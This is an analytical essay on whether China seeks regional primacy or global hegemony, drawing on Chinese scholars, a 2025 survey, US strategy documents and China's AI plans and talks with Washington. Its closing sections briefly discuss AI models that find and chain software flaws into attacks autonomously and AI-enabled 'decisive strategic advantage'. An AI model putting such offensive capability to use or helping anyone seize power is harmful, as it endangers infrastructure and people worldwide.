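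Da Wei is the most emphatic, saying in Pekingnology's *Da Wei* (2026) that China does not intend to fill any American "vacuum" and could not do so alone. He also admits that China's record trade surplus is unsustainable, which complicates its offer to defend globalisation. Shen, a scholar quoted in The Star's *China warns of ‘law of the jungle’ as US exits global bodies* (2026), likewise thinks China has "neither the capability nor the need" to step in.

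Jin is usually hawkish, and his proposal comes closer to Yan's. He argues that small states will always give in to Washington if China offers them only trade, and he wants China to combine the "Kingly Way" with the "Way of the Hegemon". Yet in the joint discussion, he, Ding and Di conclude that China has the material strength to lead but is not psychologically ready.

Ni Feng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote in *Qiushi* that America's apparent retreat is a smokescreen for a cheaper and longer campaign against China. Chinese leaders who believed this would be wary of spending heavily to take over a role that America might not be giving up.

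Yun Sun, in *Trump 2.0*, finds that China's bilateral aid budget has grown only marginally since Washington cut its own aid, and that China's multilateral aid fell in 2026. Chinese officials have become slightly more willing to use the word "leadership". Asia Times (2026) notes that they still prefer "guiding" or "contributing", but that foreign minister Wang Yi referred in December 2025 to China's capacity to lead new endeavours.

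The more aggressive proposals mostly concern China's own region and its economic interests abroad. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Beijing think tank, wants economic red lines as clear as the one over Taiwan, covering Chinese investments, supply chains, trade with partners such as Iran, and access to sea lanes. Zheng and Shen Yi of Fudan University suggest reopening the question of who owns the Ryukyu Islands, in response to Japan's stance on Taiwan. Beijing still makes no such claim officially, but scholars can evidently publish the idea.

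### Whether scholars would know of a plan

Wang Jisi wrote in 2011 that it was "open to debate" whether China had a grand strategy, and that the government had published no document setting one out. *Grand Designs*, which quotes him, adds that even after the debate moved on, the leadership had not announced an authoritative formula. Doshi would answer that the strategy lies in Party guidelines rather than one document.

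Disagreement among Chinese scholars is stronger evidence against a plan for hegemony if many people would have to know about the plan. If Xi had discussed it with only a few colleagues, scholars would argue just as they do now. But the kind of strategy Doshi describes requires diplomats, military officers and trade officials to work towards the same end for years. Scholars who brief those officials would probably learn its outline and give increasingly similar advice. Instead, they disagree about alliances, Russia, non-interference and whether America is retreating.

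Some of their denials deserve little weight because they were addressed to foreigners. Yan told an interviewer for SYNAPSE's *China has no intention to replace US as a global leader* (2026) that China was only responding to what America abandoned, which is what Beijing would want him to say. But Da Wei was speaking to a Shanghai news outlet, and Ding, Jin and Di to a nationalist Chinese website whose readers would have enjoyed a promise of world leadership, so their caution is more persuasive. It suggests that global hegemony is not an agreed goal among China's foreign-policy experts, though it is much weaker evidence of what Xi privately hopes for.

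### What the public says it wants

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, and the Carter Center surveyed the Chinese public between 25 April and 16 June 2025. Interviewers telephoned randomly selected mobile numbers in mainland China and completed 1,002 interviews with adults. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, report the answers to a question about whether China should play a shared leadership role in the world, a dominant one or none:

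| Group | Shared | Dominant | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| With a college degree | 57% | 35% | Not reported |

The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Divided About Seeking Global Dominance* puts support for a dominant role at 40%, a figure that probably reflects rounding. Women were more likely than men to choose dominance, by 45% to 38%, and people under 30 were the most likely to favor shared leadership. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 66% of Americans prefer shared leadership.

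The seven-point lead for sharing is less secure than it looks. The survey's design makes its 1,002 interviews about as precise as 566 from a simple random sample. The margin of error on the gap between the two answers is then:

1.96 × √[(0.48 + 0.41 − 0.07²) ÷ 566] ≈ 0.078

This is 7.8 points, slightly more than the gap itself, so the two camps could be equal in size.

Some people are afraid to answer surveys frankly, which causes an error that a larger sample would not remove. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick measured this effect in experiments published in *The China Quarterly* in 2024. When they asked people directly, more than 90% said they supported the Party. They then gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal their view of any single statement. Estimated support fell to between 50% and 70%.

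A question about world leadership is less dangerous to answer than one about the Party, but people may still misreport their views, and the error could run in either direction. Because Beijing condemns hegemony, cautious people who want dominance might say "shared". If 15% of them did, true support for dominance would be about 48% (41% ÷ 0.85), higher than support for sharing. But others might choose "dominant" to sound patriotic to a stranger on the telephone. Graduates' higher support for sharing could reflect either their real opinions or their greater familiarity with the official line.

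"Dominant" may also mean less to respondents than to foreign analysts. In the same survey, 77% agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions within the UN even if it sometimes had to compromise. Since 41% wanted dominance, at least 18% of respondents must have wanted dominance and also accepted compromise.

The survey result is a poor guide to what Xi wants, because the public does not choose his foreign policy and learns about the world largely through media he controls. It is more useful for judging whether the public would hold the Party to its peaceful promises. After decades of official denials that China seeks hegemony, about four in ten respondents still said that China should be dominant, and they seem unlikely to punish a leader who pursued dominance.

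## How US government assessments have described China's aims

American intelligence agencies intercept messages and recruit informants to try to learn what Xi privately hopes for, which articles and surveys cannot show. The US government publishes some of their conclusions. Since 2000, its official documents have variously described China's aims as regional, undecided and global, and two recent strategy documents barely describe them.

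### What each document is for

US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which mostly covers dangers in the coming year and does not recommend policy. In the March 2026 edition, they promise "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence", but they do not reveal their sources and keep further detail for classified briefings.

Congress has required the Pentagon to report on China's armed forces and strategy every year since 2000. The 25th edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. The department can draw on intelligence for the report, but it also asks Congress for money to counter the forces the report describes.

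A National Security Strategy sets out the president's policy, and a president's description of China in it is partly an argument for what he plans to do. Every administration since Ronald Reagan's has produced one, according to Lawfare. The White House released its *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) on 4 December. The Pentagon then sets military priorities in a National Defense Strategy, which by law should support the president's strategy, as CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* explains. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, released its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) on 23 January.

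### The wording since 2000

In its first report, in June 2000, the Pentagon wrote that China wanted to be the leading power in Asia, strong enough that no other country would take a major step there without considering Chinese interests. In 2005 it was less sure, placing China at a "strategic crossroads" between peaceful integration and dominance over a growing area, and admitting that outsiders knew little about Chinese motives. As late as 2015, President Obama welcomed the rise of a "stable, peaceful, and prosperous China" in his National Security Strategy.

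The first Trump administration stopped welcoming China's rise. In its 2017 National Security Strategy, it accused China of trying to push the United States out of the Indo-Pacific, and in the Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy, it added that China would later seek global preeminence. *United States Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China*, a White House paper of May 2020, described a Chinese attempt to transform the international order. The Biden administration also described China's aims as global in its 2022 National Security Strategy.

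| Date | Document | Stated Chinese aim | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Pentagon report | Pre-eminence in Asia | Regional |
| July 2005 | Pentagon report | Undecided, at a "strategic crossroads" | Open |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | "Displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific region" | Regional |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy | Regional hegemony first, "global preeminence" later | Both, in sequence |
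| May 2020 | Strategic Approach | An international order that suits the Party's interests and ideology | Global |
| November 2021 | Pentagon report | "Match or surpass" US global influence and displace US alliances in the Indo-Pacific | Both |
| October 2022 | National Security Strategy | "Reshape the international order" and become the world's leading power | Global |
| February 2023 | Annual Threat Assessment | Pre-eminence in East Asia and the status of a major world power | Mainly regional |
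| 4 December 2025 | National Security Strategy | No general aim in the section on Asia, which warns against domination by any competitor | Mainly regional |
| 23 December 2025 | Pentagon report | Displace the United States as "the world's most powerful nation" | Global |
| January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | Little about aims; the goal is to stop anyone, "including China", from dominating the US or its allies | Mainly regional |
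| March 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | "Dominate its region and challenge Washington's leadership" | Regional, with a global challenge |

The assessments that attribute global aims to China describe different ambitions. One is to reshape the international order, which means changing its rules. Another is to be the most powerful nation, which only requires ranking above the others. The United States had the world's largest economy for decades before 1945 without enforcing rules worldwide. The Pentagon's December 2025 claim that China seeks to be the most powerful nation could therefore be true even if China does not seek global hegemony.

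### What changed the wording

By 2017, China's conduct had given any American administration reasons to worry. Beijing had built runways in the Spratlys and rejected the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, and that October Xi told the Party congress that he wanted China to be a global leader by mid-century. The Trump administration published its National Security Strategy two months later. Biden disagreed with Trump on much else but kept the harsher account of China's aims, which suggests that it was more than one president's opinion.

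At least one assessment drew on new evidence, though that evidence was public. The 2020 White House paper quoted Xi's January 2013 speech predicting the end of capitalism, and *Qiushi* had published the long version only a year earlier. None of these documents reveals a secret Chinese plan for world leadership, and outsiders cannot tell whether classified evidence informed their wording.

Diplomacy best explains the latest change in how the US government describes China. According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, the 2025 National Security Strategy and the 2026 National Defense Strategy were reportedly late because officials were arguing about China during that autumn's trade talks. The defense strategy does not list China's coercive acts, nor does it call China a strategic competitor, as the Pentagon did in 2018 and 2022. The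 CSIS analysis suggests that the Pentagon wanted to leave Trump more options before his expected April visit to China.

The 2026 defense strategy does not address whether China would seek global pre-eminence after regional hegemony, probably more because of the negotiations with Beijing than because of any new view of Beijing's intentions. China had not become gentler since the 2018 strategy, which attributed a global aim to it, as its treatment of Japan in November 2025 showed. Elbridge Colby helped lead the work on the 2018 strategy and was the Pentagon's policy chief when the 2026 strategy came out. In between, he argued that China would seek regional hegemony and then global pre-eminence.

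Nadia Schadlow, who led the drafting of the 2017 strategy, told The Wire China that she saw no significant differences in Trump's approach to China between his two terms. She may be right about the substance. The Pentagon still plans a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain. It warns that a power dominating the Indo-Pacific could "effectively veto" American access to the centre of the world economy, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Pivots National Security Focus To China, Indo-Pacific In 2026 Defense Strategy*. It also calls China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century, according to ThePrint. These statements concern China's power and what Americans would lose, so they would justify the same defences whatever Beijing wanted.

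In December 2025, the White House similarly wrote that a "potentially hostile power" might charge tolls in the South China Sea or close it at will, but did not say that China planned to. It hinted at a larger aim only in its pages on Latin America, which described a choice between an "American-led world" and a "parallel one" under the influence of distant countries.

The type of document also affects the wording. In October 2022 the Biden White House wrote that China wanted to be the world's leading power. Four months later the intelligence agencies described China's aims as pre-eminence in East Asia and a major role in the world. Under Trump, the Pentagon report of December 2025 and the intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 differed in the same way. These are only two cases, and an assessment of the coming year has less reason to discuss China's goals for 2049. But readers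 who rely only on White House strategies and Pentagon reports will get a more global picture of China's aims than the intelligence agencies have published.

In March 2026 the agencies said China wants to overcome what it sees as American containment, move freely at sea, reduce the US military presence near its borders and fend off challenges to its legitimacy. These aims fit the regime-security and regional-primacy readings. The agencies also think China wants to shape world events and values a stable economic relationship with Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found similar concerns about Party rule in Beijing's May 2025 white paper on national security. According to the commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), Beijing warned in the white paper that development problems could become security risks,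 and used this to justify the Party's "absolute leadership" over the economy.

### The Pentagon report of December 2025

The Pentagon's executive summary says that China wants to displace the United States and calls the PLA a key part of that ambition, but the report offers little direct support for this claim. Its first chapter describes China's national strategy briefly and in milder terms, saying that China wants national rejuvenation by 2049, more power to shape events and a world-class military. Erickson notes that this edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out general background, so some of the reasoning may be in earlier editions. However, the 2021 edition said "match or surpass", which allowed for a China equal to the United States.

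Most of the military evidence is about a war near China. The Pentagon points out that the PLA measures itself against a "strong enemy", the United States, and that its top strategy calls for mobilising the whole nation to overcome that enemy. The Pentagon thinks the PLA's goal of "strategic decisive victory" probably refers to a war over Taiwan in which the United States intervenes. It adds that the PLA considers itself the weaker side and is expanding its nuclear forces partly to restrain the Americans. A government with purely regional aims would do all of this, because any general preparing to take Taiwan would have to plan for American intervention.

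In assessing China's reach beyond Asia, the Pentagon relies mainly on its forecast that the PLA will be able to operate worldwide, which it calls a "logical" result of China's growing wealth. Offensive realists would agree, but the Pentagon is inferring power from wealth, which doesn't show how Beijing would use that power.

The report's account of core interests goes beyond the public record. The Pentagon writes that China's leaders have extended the term to their claims in the South China Sea, the Senkakus and Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Beijing has not clearly said this in public about the South China Sea or the Senkakus. The Pentagon also says that China wants to expand its territorial claims as well as defend them, but those claims have grown very little since the early 1950s. The Pentagon may have secret evidence, or it may be using the words loosely.

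The Pentagon treats the repeated omission of "peaceful unification" from important statements as one sign that Beijing has moved from deterring Taiwan's independence to forcing unification. One of its examples is the Chinese government's annual work report of March 2025, but it also says that only one such report in the previous five years had used the phrase. Leaving it out was therefore normal, and Chinese officials later repeated that peaceful unification was still their basic policy. China's military exercises around Taiwan are better evidence of growing pressure than the missing phrase.

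In the preface, the Pentagon says that the United States does not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and wants only to stop any country in the Indo-Pacific from dominating the United States or its allies. This aim is consistent with warning that China wants to be the world's most powerful nation if, as Colby has argued, China must dominate Asia before it can achieve global pre-eminence. Washington could then block China's global ambition by defending the First Island Chain, without trying to weaken China everywhere or remove the Party. But denying China control of nearby seas would not be enough if it could overtake the United States through technology and trade alone.

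The reassurance, like Xi's promise never to seek hegemony, is also hard to believe on its own, because an American government that wanted to strangle China would be unlikely to say so. But the public wording is new. CSIS reports that recent defense strategies had not included such assurances, although American officials had given Beijing similar ones in private. In January 2026 the Pentagon added that protecting American interests did not require "regime change", which matters most if the Party's leaders mainly fear losing power.

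### Beijing's replies

Beijing has usually responded to these assessments by accusing Washington of inventing Chinese ambitions. After the 2017 strategy, the foreign ministry told the United States to stop deliberately distorting China's intentions and to give up its "Cold War mentality". In September 2020, a defence ministry spokesman responded to that year's Pentagon report by calling the United States the "destroyer of world peace".

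In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon wrote that China probably wanted to use calmer relations on the Indian border to keep India from moving closer to the United States. In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of distorting China's defence policy and sowing discord between China and other countries.

The state newspaper China Daily mocked the report on 26 December. In *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) said that it spoke "with two voices", one describing an unstoppable threat and the other offering reassurance, and that its real purpose was to get money from Congress. They also complained that it had no table of contents, although the published report has one. Their point about money is fair and is a reason to check the Pentagon's claims, but it does not show that those claims are false.

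Chinese specialists were more careful about the January strategy. CSIS quotes one at a foreign ministry think tank who welcomed a "significant softening" of American rhetoric but did not think Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China. Foreign analysts draw much the same distinction between Beijing's words and its policy.

### Secret sources and public incentives

American agencies can learn things that scholars cannot, such as what a Chinese general tells a colleague or how many missiles China has in its silos. But the agencies' access to the leadership may be poor. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had broken up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012 and killed at least a dozen informants. Outsiders do not know how much of the network the CIA has rebuilt. Even a well-placed informant who knew about next year's military exercises might not know what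 Xi would do with a much stronger China in 2049.

Under the US intelligence agencies' standards, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. In March 2026 the agencies wrote that Chinese officials "probably" fear that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, will make Washington more willing to attack in a crisis. But they stated without a qualifier that China aims to dominate its region, and the Pentagon likewise gave no probability for its claim that China aims to displace the United States. Readers cannot tell whether the agencies and the Pentagon thought these aims too obvious to qualify or were repeating an accepted view.

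Political pressure can affect intelligence assessments as well as strategies. The foreword to the 2026 threat assessment praises Trump for "sealing" the Mexican border, which weakens the assessment's claim to independence. Intelligence officials also had reason to avoid upsetting his diplomacy with Xi. The judgement that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 suited that diplomacy, though it may well be correct. The Pentagon's harsher claim that China seeks to displace the United States is somewhat more credible because it did not suit that diplomacy, but the Pentagon also had a budget to defend.

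Official documents are not always independent of the scholars who cite them. Doshi joined Biden's National Security Council after writing *The Long Game*, and Colby worked on the defense strategies of 2018 and 2026. Where their books and the government's wording agree, both may reflect the same person's opinion.

US assessments deserve considerable weight on China's forces, exercises and plans for the next year or two, because secret sources help most on these subjects and mistakes soon become apparent. Their judgements about China's ultimate aims deserve about as much weight as a well-informed scholar's, and less when the wording changes with a trade negotiation.

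## What China says it wants from artificial intelligence

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". A plan that the Chinese government published in 2017 also sets a goal for 2030. But that plan contains nothing about displacing the United States, and English versions of the goal differ in how ambitious they make it.

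### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 five-year plan

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In the Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), officials wrote that China should seize a major strategic opportunity and build a "first-mover advantage". They set targets for three dates, and China Justice Observer (2017) summarised the main technical ones:

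| Year | Technical target | Core AI industry | Including related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | A significant breakthrough in basic theory | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications generally world-leading | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The targets for the core industry required it to grow by about 21% a year for ten years:

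(1,000 ÷ 150)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.21

A Chinese government research institute estimated that the industry had already passed 900 billion yuan in 2024. American companies still had the best models that year, so China could come close to its 2030 sales target without overtaking the United States.

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which is separate from the four global initiatives he has launched since 2021. He called on governments to respect one another's sovereignty, test AI systems according to their risk, keep them under human control and be cautious about military uses. He also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, a complaint about American controls on chip exports, which Washington had tightened the day before.

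Premier Li Qiang followed this with a 13-point action plan in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Li offered other countries cooperation on computing infrastructure, open-source software and technical standards, and supported the UN's work on AI. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea to APEC leaders in South Korea that autumn, but they did not collectively endorse it when they met in Shenzhen a year later.

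In August 2025 the State Council told Chinese officials to spread AI through the economy under a policy called "AI Plus". The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council called for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but did not explain how to measure that rate.

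The Central Committee's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan called for the use of AI across the economy ("AI Plus") and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other technologies that foreign governments can withhold. They also called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces. The legislature adopted the plan in March 2026.

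### Growth, control and standing

Chinese officials devote much of their AI plans to ordinary uses in factories, hospitals and offices. China's workforce is shrinking, so the Party needs new sources of growth. Xi has worried about waste, and in July 2025 he asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars.

Self-reliance is a separate aim that can conflict with growth, because Chinese companies would often do better with American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can obtain under US export licences. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he thought they were trying to build their own supply and were probably many years behind. If Beijing is discouraging the purchases, it is accepting slower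 progress in order to become independent, which is better evidence of its priorities than a slogan about self-reliance.

In 2017, Chinese officials wrote that AI could detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, and would play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to prevent the chatbots from producing calls to overthrow the state or the socialist system. These rules can make models less useful, which the Party accepts in order to protect its rule.

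The PLA wants AI to analyse intelligence, help commanders make decisions and control drones. The 2017 plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their work, which makes China's civilian progress more worrying for other countries. However, the Pentagon also buys AI from private companies, and almost any large military would want these tools.

China seeks international standing most visibly through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. A headquarters in Shanghai would please governments that feel left out of American-led meetings and would give Chinese officials some influence over the agenda, but no power over governments that declined to join.

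### "A major centre" or "the main centre"

The 2017 plan's goal for 2030 includes the phrase 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which refers to a world AI innovation centre. The word 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "major" or "main". Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, so the grammar does not show whether the world would have one such centre or several.

The government's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives the goal as "a global innovation center", and AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* uses "leading world center". Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, wrote for the state broadcaster CGTN that China expected to be "the world's premier" centre. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which many English-speaking analysts use, has "the world's primary AI innovation center". The stronger reading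 is not only an American one, since CGTN published very similar wording the day after the plan appeared.

A few lines into the plan's Chinese text, officials use the same words, 世界主要, for "the world's major developed countries", which plainly means several countries. So "a major centre" is a natural translation, though this does not rule out "the main centre", because there could plausibly be just one such centre.

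The other half of the 2030 goal is better evidence of ambition. In 2017 officials wanted China's AI to keep up with the world's "advanced" level (先进) by 2020 and to be generally "leading" (领先) by 2030. Chinese technical appraisals rank "leading" above "advanced", so the change of word was probably deliberate. China would miss the goal if it were still clearly behind the United States in 2030, but it could meet it by drawing level.

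The Chinese wording therefore supports the claim that Beijing wants to be at the forefront of AI by 2030, perhaps jointly with the United States. The US intelligence agencies went further, writing that China aims to displace the United States. They may have secret evidence for this, or they may have relied on the stronger translation. The officials who wrote the plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, were thinking about technologies such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, so their goal is poor evidence of what Xi would want from much more powerful systems.

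### What Xi and the Politburo have said about advanced AI

About once a month, the Politburo holds a study session where a specialist lectures and Xi comments, and state media then publish a summary. Two of these sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025, were about AI.

In 2018 Xi called AI an important means of "winning the initiative" in global technological competition. He wanted China to lead in theoretical research, and he wanted its companies and laboratories to hold the "commanding heights" of key technologies. In 2025 he told his colleagues to face up to China's gaps and work on high-end chips and basic software. He called AI's opportunities and risks unprecedented, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies.

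At both sessions Xi said AI must be safe, reliable and "controllable". American readers may take this to mean that AI should stay under human control, a concern Xi has expressed elsewhere. Chinese officials also use the word for technology that foreigners cannot cut off, and the Party wants to control what AI tells Chinese citizens. A leader who calls for controllable AI could have all three concerns or only the last two.

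In April 2023, the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The short summary of the meeting did not define the term, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people at most mental work) or general-purpose AI (such as a chatbot that can do many tasks).

None of these statements mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or decisive AI, meaning AI so far ahead that its owner could overcome rivals' resistance, including their military deterrents. The 2025 proposals for the five-year plan use "decisive" to describe the breakthroughs Beijing wants in chips, machine tools and software. Some Chinese executives are bolder. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, but he was promoting his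 company's cloud services and was not speaking for the leadership.

Xi's silence on decisive AI is weaker evidence of his aims than how Beijing obtains computing power. If China's leaders believed that decisive AI was close and that the winner would take everything, they should be buying every good chip they can get. The small number of H200 orders therefore suggests that they do not expect such AI soon. But Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in overseas data centres, and American officials suspect smuggling, so legal orders do not show how much computing power China is acquiring.

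### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. A few days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

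Later that week, Xi and Trump met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes official texts in which the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments plan to discuss machines more capable than people.

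Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing thus kept its own term without contradicting Trump.

The two governments also had different hopes for the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three possible subjects: agreeing on what counts as a serious risk, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving other countries more of a voice in governing AI, which Beijing has long demanded. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

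A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would be hard to run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. If the governments had no trusted way to explain such an accident, either might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

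Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had objected.

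Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decisions. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) points out that China's account did not mention any limits on military systems. Neither government has said how anyone would check compliance, or whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike, so the agreement would do little to restrict either army.

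UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set the next session of the US-China dialogue on artificial intelligence for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argued that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would go much further than a hotline because they would affect which products companies could sell.

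### What the three readings predict

Leaders who mainly wanted to stay in power would use AI to produce growth, watch the population and reduce China's dependence on foreign chips. Leaders seeking regional primacy would want all of this too, along with drones and targeting systems that could keep American forces away from Taiwan. Leaders seeking global hegemony would also want technological leadership and institutions through which China could set rules for others. The Chinese documents include material that fits each of these aims, but most of it would be almost equally likely under all three.

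China's restrictions on what chatbots can say fit the regime-security reading best, because they show the Party putting its rule ahead of a better product. But they are weak evidence against larger ambitions, since a government seeking hegemony would also censor its own citizens. Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy suggests that it is not relying entirely on a sudden technological victory, though a strong AI industry would help it compete for one later.

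China's goals of leading in AI by 2030 and basing a global AI organisation in Shanghai fit the global-hegemony reading somewhat better. But a proud government with modest territorial aims might also want both. France, for example, has wanted leadership in aviation and hosts UNESCO's headquarters. The proposed organisation would be stronger evidence of hegemonic aims if Beijing used it to impose rules on countries that had not accepted them, for instance by cutting off their access to Chinese AI.

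Beijing has given up little by calling for shared rules and human control while American companies lead, because any limits on the most advanced systems would slow the United States first. If Chinese companies took a clear lead and Beijing still accepted outside checks on their best models, that would be real evidence against a plan for hegemony.

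## How a Chinese lead in AI would be used under each reading

China does not currently lead in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Any account of how Beijing would use a lead is therefore a forecast, and its actions would depend heavily on the size of the lead.

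With a modest lead, China's models would be perhaps a year ahead of anyone else's, but other countries would still have good models and could retaliate against an attack. With a decisive lead, China could prevent them from retaliating. Writers on AI call this a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

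### A modest lead

Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones and China deploys them faster. In this scenario, Beijing automates repression at home, and the PLA's hackers get into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the Global South, offering cheap models that are good enough for most customers, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

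China could do more with a slight lead in AI than if it were slightly behind. Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with Chinese companies and wants Washington to tighten the chip controls that hold them back. But the uses it lists are plausible, and Beijing already pursues most of them. The three readings differ over where Beijing would stop:

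| Reading | Main uses of a modest lead | What Beijing would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regime security | Surveillance, censorship and growth at home; tracking critics abroad; deterring Taiwan from declaring independence | How distant countries govern themselves, and US alliances that do not threaten the Party |
| Regional primacy | The same, plus cyberattacks and drones to coerce Taiwan, and pressure on Japan and the Philippines to limit US forces | Most politics outside Asia, apart from trade routes |
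| Global hegemony | The same, plus technical standards and AI exports that make distant governments depend on China | Very little, except fights that could lead to nuclear war |

More surveillance inside China would reveal little about Beijing's aims abroad, and pressure on Taiwan would reveal only slightly more. Better AI would help the PLA find ships and direct drones, but a modest lead would not make a war over Taiwan safe for Xi.

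Chinese companies would also sell AI abroad for profit whatever the Party wanted, so the terms of sale would be better evidence of its aims than the number of customers. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers and keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, while one who rents a model from a Chinese data centre could lose access overnight. A government that wanted other countries to depend on it would push its companies to rent out their models. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, but they may be doing so simply to earn more money.

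### Writers who fear a decisive lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compares it to the advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. The coalition beat Iraq's huge army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI began improving itself very quickly.

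Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similar fears. In an essay of June 2026, he wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Five months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had ranked the Party first among the groups he feared might misuse AI to seize power, ahead of democracies with advanced AI and AI companies such as his own. He also warned that whoever leads in AI might pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help to design the next.

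Neither writer relies on evidence that the Party wants to rule the world. Aschenbrenner says he does not know its intentions and allows that it might leave other countries alone. Amodei says he puts the Party first because China combines strong AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. These are good reasons to worry, since even a small chance of conquest would justify precautions. But they do not show which of the three readings is right.

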